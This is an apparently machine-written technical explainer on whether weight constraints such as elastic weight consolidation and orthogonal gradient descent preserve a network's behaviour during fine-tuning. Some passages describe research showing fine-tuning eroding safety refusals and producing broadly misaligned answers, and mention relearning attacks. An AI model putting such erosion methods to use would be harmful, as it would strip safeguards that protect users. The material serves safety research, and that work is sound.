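# What Constraints on a Neural Network's Weights Can and Cannot Guarantee About Preserved Behavior

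## What it means to preserve a behavior by constraining weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets. The trainer chooses a loss, a score that is higher when the network's outputs on some data are worse, and computes its gradient, the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. The trainer then moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats both steps many times. A dataset and a loss together make up a task. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on new data, such as training a general language model on legal documents.

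Further training also causes unintended changes. The severe form is catastrophic forgetting, in which performance on an old task collapses as the network learns a new one. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, explain that this happens mainly because weights that mattered for the old task change to suit the new one. Language models can also change in ways that the usual tests miss. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal data. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, rose by 0.4 percent, while its robustness across languages fell by 16.4 percent. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes.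 The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

Even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with up to 85.7 percent of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10 percent.

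Kirkpatrick and colleagues accept that mixing old data into the new training prevents forgetting, but the stored data must then grow in proportion to the number of tasks. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds privacy to the obstacles, and people who fine-tune somebody else's model usually never had its training data. Retesting everything after each update is also difficult. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is expensive and slow, and that the data needed may be missing. Restricting the weights is appealing because it requires little or no old data once the trainer has recorded, at the end of the old training, where the weights stood and which of them mattered. However, the restriction applies to the weights rather than to the behavior people want to preserve.

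### Behavior and weights

Behavior here means a network's outputs on a stated set or distribution of inputs. Different weights can produce the same behavior.

A network's weights can change a lot without changing its outputs. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might take a number x and output b·max(0, a·x). The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, is a standard building block that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6x for positive x and 0 otherwise. With a = 1000 and b = 0.006, the output is the same for every x, even though the two settings are far apart in weight space (the space in which each point is one full setting of the weights).

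*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists weight changes that leave a network's function unchanged in real architectures. One can swap two hidden neurons along with their connections, or rescale the weights on either side of a ReLU, as above. In the attention layers of a language model, one can multiply one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and undo the effect in its partner. Formally, such a change g satisfies f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for every weight setting θ and every input x. Weight space therefore divides into classes of settings that compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) explains that this produces flat valleys in the loss.

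The stated set of inputs matters just as much. Suppose the only behavior to preserve in the two-weight network is its output on negative numbers. Then a can take any positive value and b any value without changing that output, though the output on positive numbers may change completely.

Conversely, a single weight change can alter many behaviors, because the same weights help compute the outputs for many inputs. Raising b from 3 to 3.1 changes the output at every positive x. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) concluded in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* that a change in the weights may be a poor proxy for the change in the function, and proposed measuring and limiting the change in the function directly.

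### How the old loss rises

If weight changes are a poor proxy in general, the next thing to know is which weight changes do damage. Write θ₀ for the weights at the end of old-task training, Δ for the change since then, and L for the old task's loss. Forgetting, as a quantity, is the rise L(θ₀ + Δ) − L(θ₀). Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning*, expand it around θ₀:

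forgetting = gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ + O(‖Δ‖³)

The first term multiplies g, the gradient of the old loss at θ₀, by the step Δ. If the old training ran until the loss stopped falling, g is close to zero, and so is this term. The second term, ½ ΔᵀHΔ, measures how far the loss curves upward along Δ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the distance moved, so it is negligible for small changes but can be much larger than the other terms for large ones.

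Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along that direction. Directions with large eigenvalues are sharp, so a short step along them raises the loss a lot. Directions with eigenvalues near zero are flat. In trained networks most eigenvalues lie near zero and a few are large.

For example, suppose we train the two-weight network on the single input x = 1 with target 6, using half the squared error as the loss, so that L = ½(ab − 6)². The loss is zero at a = 2, b = 3, where the Hessian has eigenvalue 13 along (3, 2) and eigenvalue 0 along (2, −3).

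| Step from a = 2, b = 3 | New weights | Rise the second-order terms predict | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 0.36, sharp direction | a = 2.3, b = 3.2 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Length 0.36, flat direction | a = 2.2, b = 2.7 | 0 | 0.0018 |
| Length 3.6, flat direction | a = 4, b = 0 | 0 | 18 |

In the last row, a long step along a perfectly flat direction produces a network that outputs zero for every input. The set of good weight settings is curved, so a long straight step leaves it.

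Lanzillotta and colleagues use the expansion to derive a condition for avoiding forgetting. They assume that training on each task ends near a minimum of that task's loss, and that the solutions for all the tasks lie close together. Under these assumptions, an update causes no forgetting, to second order, exactly when ΔᵀHΔ = 0, with H summed over the old tasks. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) states the same result as a requirement that updates follow directions in which the old loss is flat.

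Lanzillotta and colleagues tested how close the weights must stay to θ₀ for the expansion to be accurate, using a small network that learned to read digits at a series of rotations. With a very low learning rate (the size of each training step), the weights moved an average distance of 1.23, forgetting was 0.30, and the expansion's estimate of forgetting was off by 0.15. With a high learning rate, the distance was 8.19, the forgetting 2.26 and the error 1.55. Even at the low learning rate, then, the error was half as large as the forgetting itself. A second test, which could also be run on larger networks, gave results more favorable to the approximation. The sharpest directions at θ₀ were steeper than random ones out to a certain radius, which grew with the size of the network, but not beyond it.

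Researchers disagree somewhat over what drives the second-order term. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) treats the new task's weight change as random relative to the old Hessian's eigenvectors. On that view, forgetting increases with the length of the change and decreases with the overall flatness of the old minimum. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the directions and found them far from random. Nearly 10 percent of the new-task update lay in the sharpest 0.06 percent of directions, even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences. This alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse than random changes would have, which on their own did negligible harm. This is probably the best argument for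 constraining weights, because if most of the damage comes through a few directions, blocking them should interfere little with learning the new task.

The length of the weight change still matters, and it is easy to control. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) compared two ordinary fine-tuning runs that taught a language model to use software tools. The run with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. The comparison did not isolate the effect of distance, but the result is consistent with the expansion. Neither run constrained the weights, so the result also provides a baseline that any weight constraint should beat.

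### From the Hessian to Fisher information

A network with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so practical methods need a substitute. The usual one is Fisher information, which applies to networks whose outputs are probabilities. To compute the Fisher matrix F, we draw an output for each input from the network's own predicted distribution, take the gradient of that output's log-probability, and multiply the gradient by its own transpose. F is the average of the resulting matrices.

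Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that F is the Hessian of the KL divergence between the network's output distributions before and after a weight change. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, so ½ ΔᵀFΔ approximates how much a weight change Δ alters the network's behavior, whether or not its original outputs were right. For the common losses, F also equals one part of the loss Hessian, and it equals the whole loss Hessian when the network fits its data perfectly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues rely on this match near a minimum when they use F to set how strongly their penalty, elastic weight consolidation, holds each weight in place.

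Many programs use the name "Fisher" for a different quantity, the "empirical Fisher", which replaces outputs drawn from the network with the labels in the training data. Kunstner and colleagues warn that it does not generally capture curvature. The two-weight network is an example, if we treat its output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. At a = 2, b = 3 the network fits the label perfectly, so the gradient and the empirical Fisher are both zero, although the loss has curvature 13. At a = 2.3, b = 3.2 the empirical Fisher's largest eigenvalue is about 29, while the true Fisher's has only risen from 13 to 15.5.

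Guo and colleagues conclude that refusals collapsed because fine-tuning made the route to refusal fragile. After training on the 100 harmless examples, the sharpness they measured in one component of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. But they used the empirical Fisher with refusals as the labels, and that quantity tends to grow when refusals become less likely, whatever happens to the curvature, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. Their patching experiments, which swapped internal activations between the two models, are separate evidence that the final layer matters. Still, curvature does change with the weights, even in the toy network, so a matrix computed at θ₀ gradually becomes outdated during training.

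### Four kinds of constraint

A penalty adds a term to the new task's loss that grows as the weights move away from their old values, usually faster for weights with high Fisher information. The weights can still move any distance if doing so reduces the new task's loss by more than it increases the penalty.

Freezing holds chosen weights exactly at their old values and leaves the others free. How much behavior this preserves depends on which weights are frozen. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) found that forgetting in image classifiers came mostly from the layers nearest the output. Resetting those layers to their earlier values restored much of the lost accuracy. Freezing the layers nearest the input would have protected weights whose function hardly changed anyway. Outputs can also change while some weights are frozen, because the free weights still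 affect them. In the toy network, if a is frozen at 2, training can still change every positive output through b.

Projection removes the component of each update that lies along protected directions and keeps the rest. The protected directions may be those in which the old loss curves sharply, or those that would change the network's outputs on old inputs. Projection doesn't limit how far training can move the weights in the other directions.

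A bounded region also limits how far the weights can move from θ₀. The trainer computes a region of weight settings around θ₀ and moves the weights back into it whenever an update takes them outside. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a version with a certificate, which is a proven bound on the behavior for every setting in the region.

Those authors write that penalties and freezing carry no formal guarantee, while Lanzillotta and colleagues prove guarantees for some freezing and projection methods. The two positions are compatible because the theorems mostly assume that the tasks' solutions lie close together, which nobody can confirm before the new training has happened. A certificate, by contrast, is calculated in advance for the actual network.

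Unlike all of these, constraints on outputs let the weights go anywhere as long as the outputs on some chosen inputs stay close to the originals. Examples include replay of old data, distillation (training the new network to imitate the old one's outputs) and penalties on the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs.

### Five questions for any guarantee

The expansion above covers only the average loss on the old task's data. That average can stay the same while the outputs on particular inputs become badly wrong, and the expansion doesn't cover inputs outside the dataset. For example, the legal Qwen model would have met a guarantee for MMLU-Pro questions and still lost robustness across languages.

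Guarantees differ in which updates they cover. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require the bound to hold for any new training data, including data chosen by an adversary. Other results hold only for updates from a particular algorithm or for updates in random directions. Measurements by Peng and colleagues show that random directions are a poor model of real training.

Preservation can be exact or approximate. Swapping two neurons preserves the function exactly, while the condition ΔᵀHΔ = 0 preserves the loss exactly only in the quadratic approximation. In practice, researchers usually accept some change. Thede and colleagues, for example, count a relative drop of less than 1 percent as no forgetting and one of more than 20 percent as catastrophic. The acceptable tolerance depends on the behavior. A model can lose a point on an exam without much harm, but even one answer to a request it should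 refuse may be unacceptable.

Some guarantees hold at any distance from the starting weights, and others hold only nearby. Rescaling a against b preserves the behavior however far the weights move, but the straight step along (2, −3) preserves it only near the starting point. Guarantees based on a Hessian or Fisher matrix computed at θ₀ generally have the same limit.

A weight constraint is part of a training procedure, so it applies only when whoever trains the model uses it. A developer can apply it to its own later fine-tuning, but someone who downloads the model can train it without the penalty, the freeze or the projection. Relearning attacks do this to models trained to lose dangerous knowledge. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that certified updates could support enforceable terms of use for downstream users. Enforcing them would require someone other than the user to be able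 to check that the final weights still lie inside the region.

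## Elastic weight consolidation: penalizing changes to important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is one of the best-known penalties on weight change, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer methods. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who developed it at DeepMind, compare it to springs that tie each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for weights that mattered more to the old task. They expected this to leave the network room to learn, because a large network has many weight settings that perform a new task well, and one of them probably lies close to the old solution.

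### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats the weights as unknown quantities about which data provide evidence. A prior distribution describes which weight settings are plausible before any data arrive, and Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. If the data for task A arrive first and the data for task B second, the posterior after A becomes the prior for B:

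log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the new task's loss. The second term contains all the information from the old data. If we could compute it exactly, maximizing the sum would give the same weights as training on both datasets together, without keeping the old data.

The exact posterior is intractable for a large network, so EWC approximates it with Laplace's method, which replaces −log p(θ | A) with the second-order term of the forgetting expansion, ½ ΔᵀHΔ. This treats the posterior as a normal distribution centered on the old solution θ₀.

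EWC then replaces the Hessian H with the Fisher matrix F, assuming that the network fits the old data almost perfectly. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, writes this step as H ≈ N·F for N old training examples, plus a term for the original prior, which EWC leaves out. Finally, EWC keeps only the diagonal of F, which reduces n² numbers to n for a network with n weights. The diagonal entry Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to weight i.

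The loss that EWC minimizes on the new task is

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

λ replaces N here. Huszár notes that Laplace's method tends to underestimate the posterior's spread when data are limited, and that an adjustable λ gives the trainer some control over this. So the Bayesian argument explains the penalty's shape, but the trainer finds its strength by trial and error.

### Digits and Atari games

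Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For each new task, they chose a random rearrangement of the pixels and applied it to every image. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in sequence. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as soon as training on the second began. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting, but the network could no longer learn the second task properly. With EWC, it learned all three tasks and kept high accuracy on the earlier ones. Previous methods had managed only two scrambled tasks, but EWC's error rate grew only modestly over a longer sequence.

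The Atari experiments were harder. The researchers drew ten games at random from 19 that a separately trained network could play at human level, then trained one network on them in turn, returning to each game several times. Each game contributed at most 1 point, for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10. Under ordinary training the total stayed below 1. With EWC the network learned to play several games, but it scored less than ten separate networks would have. EWC was also combined with other mechanisms, including short-term replay of recent play, a few weights reserved for each game and a component that recognized which game was being played. The penalty for a game took effect only after the network had played 20 million frames of it.

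To find out why EWC fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on one game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that was smaller on weights with high Fisher values did less damage than uniform noise, so the Fisher values were useful for judging which weights mattered. But noise added only where the Fisher matrix predicted no effect did as much damage as the noise shaped by the Fisher values. The team concluded that the method's estimates were overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

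### What the penalty limits

At the start of the new training the weights are at θ₀ and the penalty is zero. If the total loss is no higher at the end than it was at the start, it follows that

½ Σᵢ Fᵢ Δᵢ² ≤ (fall in the new task's loss) / λ

If the left side were exactly the rise in the old loss, EWC would limit that rise to the drop in the new task's loss divided by λ. With λ = 100, for example, lowering the new loss by 2 could raise the old loss by at most 0.02.

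Even in this ideal case, a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh the penalty for any amount of forgetting. The usual loss for classifiers and language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model that almost never complies with harmful requests gives compliant answers a tiny probability, so fine-tuning on data full of such answers starts with a very high loss. The limit on forgetting is therefore loosest when the new data most contradict the old behavior. A better approximation of the posterior wouldn't solve this, because the exact posterior only reproduces joint training, which is itself a compromise between old and new data.

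Raising λ tightens the limit but also slows learning, as the equal-strength penalty did on MNIST. A weight with Fᵢ = 0 can move any distance without increasing the penalty, however large λ is.

### Weights that change together

The left side of the inequality is also a poor estimate of the rise in the old loss, even for small changes, when weights affect the output jointly. Take a network whose output is the sum of two weights, with the Fisher matrix [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. If both weights increase by 1, the output rises by 2 and the old loss rises by ½ ΔᵀFΔ = 2. The diagonal penalty is ½(1 + 1) = 1, half the actual rise. If one weight increases by 1 and the other decreases by 1, the output and the old loss stay the same, but the diagonal penalty is still 1.

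The diagonal approximation's error can grow with the number of weights. If the output is the sum of n weights and each increases by 1, the full Fisher matrix gives a penalty of n²/2, while its diagonal gives n/2, which is too low by a factor of n. No Fisher matrix gives a worse ratio, so multiplying λ by n would in principle be safe. With a billion weights, however, this would also penalize harmless changes a billion times more heavily, and the network would hardly learn anything.

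In the previous section's network, with output b·max(0, a·x), this error combines with the error of the quadratic approximation. At a = 2, b = 3, the Fisher matrix for the input x = 1 is [[9, 6], [6, 4]]. Moving to a = 4, b = 6 raises the old loss by 162. The quadratic approximation with the full matrix gives a rise of only 72, because it treats the curvature as constant when it actually increases. Using only the diagonal gives 36. Moving to a = 3, b = 2 instead leaves every output unchanged, but the diagonal penalty is 6.5.

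Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, measured the error of the diagonal approximation in a real network. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and made it small enough that they could compute its full empirical Fisher matrix. The relative error of the diagonal was close to 1.0 at every noise level, about the same as replacing the whole matrix with zeros. A single direction dominated the matrix, with an eigenvalue typically 10 to 100 times larger than the others. They therefore built a version of EWC that penalizes movement along this one direction and needs no more computing resources than the diagonal version.

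Used alone, the better approximation did not lead to less forgetting than the diagonal one. Wang and colleagues trained larger diffusion models on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in 20 stages of 50 classes each. They measured forgetting as the rise in FID, a score that is lower when generated images are more like real ones. With the penalty alone, forgetting was 34.2 for the diagonal and 41.3 for the single direction. When they also trained the model to imitate its earlier version on images it had generated, forgetting was 25.8 with the diagonal penalty and 15.2 with the single direction, compared with 46.2 for imitation alone. These figures are averages of three runs, which varied widely.

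Wang and colleagues explain that the good weight settings for successive tasks were too far apart until imitation brought them closer. If so, a more accurate Fisher matrix helps only when a good new solution already exists near the old one, which was EWC's original assumption.

### More than two tasks

When training on a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept a separate penalty for each earlier task, centered on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár objects that this counts the first task twice, because its penalty already shaped the weights learned on the second. The Bayesian derivation leads to a single penalty centered on the latest weights, with a strength equal to the sum of the earlier Fisher values.

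For example, suppose a network has one weight, and tasks A, B and C have the losses ½θ², ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 4)². Joint training gives θ = 2. With λ and every Fisher value set to 1, EWC reaches 0 after training on A and 1 after training on B. If we keep two penalties, centered on 0 and 1, training on C ends at about 1.67, too close to A's optimum. With Huszár's single penalty, centered on 1 with strength 2, it ends at 2, the same as joint training. Storage for the single penalty also doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

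In a 2018 letter, *Reply to Huszár: The elastic weight consolidation penalty is empirically valid*, the original authors defended the penalty on the grounds that it works well in practice. Huszár's note suggests that both sides could be right, because giving later tasks a larger λ can partly cancel the bias, and automatic tuning may do this without anyone noticing. But good results after tuning don't restore the link to the Bayesian derivation, which was the reason to expect the penalty to track the old loss.

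### Which Fisher?

Kirkpatrick and colleagues didn't specify how they computed the Fisher values, and later programs compute them differently. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of these methods. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, each divided into five tasks of two classes, with λ tuned separately for each method. The table gives the average final accuracy over 30 runs, in percent.

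| Way of computing the Fisher values | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: every possible label, weighted by the network's probabilities | 99.12 | 84.91 |
| Exact, on only 500 old examples | 98.93 | 84.57 |
| One label per example, drawn from the network's probabilities | 99.12 | 83.77 |
| The label in the training data (empirical Fisher) | 99.12 | 83.28 |
| Empirical Fisher, adding up the gradients of 128 examples before squaring | 99.11 | 83.38 |
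| No penalty | 85.41 | 69.53 |

van de Ven recommends the exact version, on fewer examples if computing time is short. The evidence for higher accuracy is modest, since the gap of 1.6 points between the exact and the empirical Fisher on CIFAR-10 is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs were independent. The effect on λ is much larger. The last version in the list, which two popular software libraries use, needed a λ orders of magnitude higher than the exact one on MNIST, partly because gradients with opposite signs cancel before squaring. Someone who copies λ from a paper with a different implementation may therefore get almost no protection.

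The empirical Fisher is also zero where the network fits its data perfectly, as in the two-weight network. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that old examples the network answers correctly with high confidence therefore add almost nothing to EWC's importance estimates. In a two-class problem, if the outputs respond equally to the weights, an example whose correct answer has a probability of 0.99 counts 1/2,500 as much as one at 0.5. With the true Fisher, it counts about 1/25 as much. Mislabeled examples, by contrast, count heavily. They supplied 78 percent of the total importance in a small network that Wiest trained with 5 percent of the labels flipped.

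Wiest's remedy divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its gradient at the output, so that confident examples count about as much as the others. On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, this raised final accuracy by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95 percent confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). The difference was much larger in an image segmentation test, where the network learned to outline 15 kinds of object and then five more. On a scale from 0 to 1, forgetting was 0.71 both without a penalty and with ordinary EWC, and 0.24 with the correction. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the same problem by reversing the network's output scores before estimating importance.

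### Fisher penalties in language models

EWC also reduces forgetting somewhat in language models. Wiest trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-weight model, on a series of language tasks. Average forgetting was 0.114 without a penalty, 0.076 with EWC, and 0.005 with a version that also gave more weight to unusual examples, but these figures come from the best configuration of each method. In a separate comparison with settings fixed in advance, dividing by gradient size made little difference on language tasks.

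*Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) uses a Fisher penalty to preserve refusals and other safety behavior. Its method, AlignGuard-LoRA, builds on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by keeping each original weight matrix fixed and training a small addition to it, the product AB of two narrow matrices. AlignGuard-LoRA computes the empirical Fisher matrix, takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and splits AB into the part along those directions and the rest. It penalizes the first part in proportion to its Fisher values, as EWC would with a full Fisher matrix. Further terms stabilize the second part and penalize overlap between the two.

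To measure the effect, Das and colleagues built DriftCheck, a set of 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful one-line prompts. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on a range of language tasks and compared its refusals before and after. Ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning both reduced refusals substantially. With AlignGuard-LoRA, refusals fell by up to 50 percent less, and performance on the new tasks was similar. Even in that best case, if ordinary fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate from 98 to 78 percent, AlignGuard-LoRA would still leave the model answering 12 percent of harmful requests. No term in the training objective sets a minimum refusal rate, so the result for one model and one set of tasks doesn't guarantee a similar result on the next fine-tuning dataset.

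The penalty also may not protect the right directions. EWC computes the Fisher matrix from the old task, but the formula in AlignGuard-LoRA uses the loss of the new one. The directions with the largest eigenvalues are therefore those that most affect the new task, and there is no general reason for refusals to depend on the same directions. Das and colleagues report that even small changes along these directions reduced refusals considerably. This shows that the directions matter for refusals, but changes along them may well disturb many other behaviors too.

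If the empirical Fisher matrix were computed from refusals, the penalty would mostly reflect borderline requests. A well-trained model refuses obviously harmful requests with near certainty, so those refusals would contribute almost nothing to the matrix. Wiest also warns that a single average over all the old data can hide weights that matter only for a small subset of inputs. The model could therefore stop refusing a kind of harmful request that is rare in the data while the penalty stays low.

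## Orthogonal gradient descent: forbidding updates along old gradients

A large enough gain on the new task outweighs a penalty such as EWC. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) instead forbids updates along some directions, however much they would lower the new loss. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) forbid the directions that change the network's outputs on old data.

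### The algorithm

When training on the old task ends, with the weights at θ₀, OGD computes the gradient of the network's output on an old example x, ∇f(θ₀, x). Each entry of this vector is the rate at which the output changes with one weight. A small step Δ in the weights changes the output on x by about ∇f·Δ, so a step at right angles to the gradient leaves that output almost unchanged.

A classifier has one output score per class, so n examples and c classes produce n × c gradients. OGD makes them perpendicular to one another with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which goes through the gradients in order and subtracts from each its components along the earlier ones. The resulting vectors v₁, v₂, … span the same directions as the originals. During training on the new task, OGD computes the gradient g of the new loss as usual and subtracts its component along each stored vector:

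g̃ = g − Σᵢ (g·vᵢ / vᵢ·vᵢ) vᵢ

The weights then take a step along −g̃. When the new task ends, its own output gradients join the stored set.

A small enough projected step, along −g̃, still lowers the new task's loss because g·g̃ equals the squared length of g̃. If g lies entirely in the forbidden directions, g̃ is zero and there is no step.

OGD avoids two of EWC's problems. When the output is the sum of two weights, OGD forbids raising both but allows raising one while lowering the other by the same amount. EWC's diagonal penalty treats these two changes alike. OGD also protects examples that the network answers confidently, because their output gradients generally don't vanish as their loss gradients do. A refusal that a model gives with near certainty would therefore still contribute a direction to protect.

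The proof that the projected step lowers the new loss applies to plain gradient descent. Adam, which most language model developers use, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's past gradients. This could turn an allowed step of (1, −1) into (0.5, −1), which is no longer at right angles to (1, 1). Farajtabar and colleagues left such optimizers to future work.

### What it costs to store gradients

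Each stored gradient has one number for every weight in the network. Farajtabar and colleagues used a small network with about 90,000 weights, so storing 200 gradients per task took about 18 million numbers. For a language model with a billion weights, 200 gradients would take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes per number. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing the gradients for all the old data prohibitive in deep learning.

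Storing every gradient would also leave the network little room to learn. MNIST has 60,000 training images with ten scores each, which makes 600,000 gradients. A network with 90,000 weights has at most 90,000 independent update directions, so these gradients could rule out nearly all of them.

Farajtabar and colleagues therefore took two shortcuts. They stored only the gradient of the correct class's score, and only for 200 examples per task, because storing more brought diminishing returns. Storage still grows with the number of tasks. Using only the correct class's gradient also weakens the constraint. Holding the correct score at 5 doesn't stop a wrong class's score from rising from 3 to 6, which would change the network's answer. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that using only this gradient is a reasonable approximation when there are many classes and the network spreads the leftover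 probability evenly over the wrong ones, but not when there are only two classes.

The table shows the percent accuracy on the first task after the network learned five tasks in sequence. The tasks were digits with scrambled pixels, digits at increasing rotations, and pairs of digits. A-GEM keeps some old examples and corrects any update that would raise the loss on them.

| Method | Scrambled | Rotated | Pairs |
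|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6 | 62.9 | 88.2 |
| EWC | 64.5 | 61.9 | 90.2 |
| A-GEM | 85.5 | 72.6 | 92.9 |
| OGD | 79.5 | 75.6 | 98.6 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 93.2 | 92.1 | 99.6 |

OGD preserved far more than EWC did, and its accuracy on the newest task was within two points of ordinary training's. It still scored 14 to 17 points below joint training on the first two series. Farajtabar and colleagues attributed some of the forgetting to the gradients they had not stored. They also found that OGD did worse at high learning rates, and that every method failed badly when the tasks were very different, such as digits rotated by more than 90 degrees.

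### Why the promise is only first-order

OGD did worse at high learning rates because the constraint controls only the first term of the change in an old output. For a step Δ,

f(θ₀ + Δ) = f(θ₀) + ∇f·Δ + ½ ΔᵀMΔ + …

where M is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. OGD sets ∇f·Δ to zero and leaves the later terms alone.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, its output on an old input is f = a × b, and the old training ended at a = b = 1. The gradient of f is (b, a), so OGD stores (1, 1) and allows only moves of the form (t, −t). After such a move the output is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². Every such move satisfies the constraint, but the output falls from 1 to 0.99 at t = 0.1, 0.75 at t = 0.5, and 0 at t = 1.

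Training can also drive the weights along this route. Suppose the new data give the same input the label 0, which contradicts the old behavior. At (1, 1) the gradient of the new squared error lies entirely along (1, 1), so OGD removes all of it and the weights don't move. But if another example has already moved the weights to (1.1, 0.9), part of the new gradient lies along the allowed line. Gradient descent then follows that line, with every step at right angles to the stored gradient, to (2, 0), where the output is 0.

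Recomputing the gradient at each step stops the contradictory label from having any effect, because the label's gradient always lies along the current output gradient and the projection removes all of it. At any point (a, b) the output gradient is (b, a), so the allowed direction is (a, −b). A step of 0.01 along it multiplies a by 1.01 and b by 0.99, and therefore the output by 0.9999. After 70 such steps, a has roughly doubled, b has roughly halved, and the output is still 0.993. With steps a tenth as long, the output is 0.9993 after the same changes in a and b.

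However, recomputation needs the old inputs, which OGD was meant to do without, and a fresh gradient for every protected example at every step.

### A guarantee when gradients stay fixed

A stored gradient never becomes outdated if the output is a linear function of the weights. In linear regression, for example, the output is w·x, so its gradient with respect to w is the input x, whatever the value of w. OGD then preserves the outputs on stored examples exactly, however far the weights move.

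Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, extended this result to neural networks that train almost like linear models. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the dot product of the output gradients at two inputs, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′). It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In very wide networks, with suitably scaled initial weights and a low learning rate, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data. In the limit of infinite width the gradients stay fixed throughout training, and so does the kernel. This is the NTK regime, or lazy regime, in which

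f(θ, x) = f(θ_init, x) + ∇f(θ_init, x)·(θ − θ_init)

where θ_init is the random starting point of all training.

We can see why width helps by enlarging the a × b example. Take n pairs of weights, each weight starting at 1 or −1, and let the output be the sum of the products aᵢbᵢ divided by √n. The gradient has length √2 for every n, so a move of length √2 along it always changes the output by 2 to first order. But the second-order change from any move of that length is at most 1/√n. This bound is 1 for one pair, which allows the drop from 1 to 0 described above, and 0.01 for 10,000 pairs.

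Bennani and colleagues proved that if a network in the NTK regime is trained with OGD, its output on any example whose gradient is in memory stays exactly what it was at the end of that example's task, however many tasks follow. In this regime, a weight update Δ changes the output by exactly ∇f·Δ, and OGD keeps Δ orthogonal to ∇f, so the output doesn't change. In terms of the kernel, the projection sets the influence of every new example on every stored one to zero.

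Protecting all the old training data this way requires what Bennani and colleagues call infinite memory. An old input outside the memory gets the same exact protection only if its gradient is a linear combination of stored ones. For new inputs drawn from an old task's distribution, Bennani and colleagues prove a statistical bound on the average error, and the bound becomes looser as successive tasks become less similar.

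### How far trained networks depart from the regime

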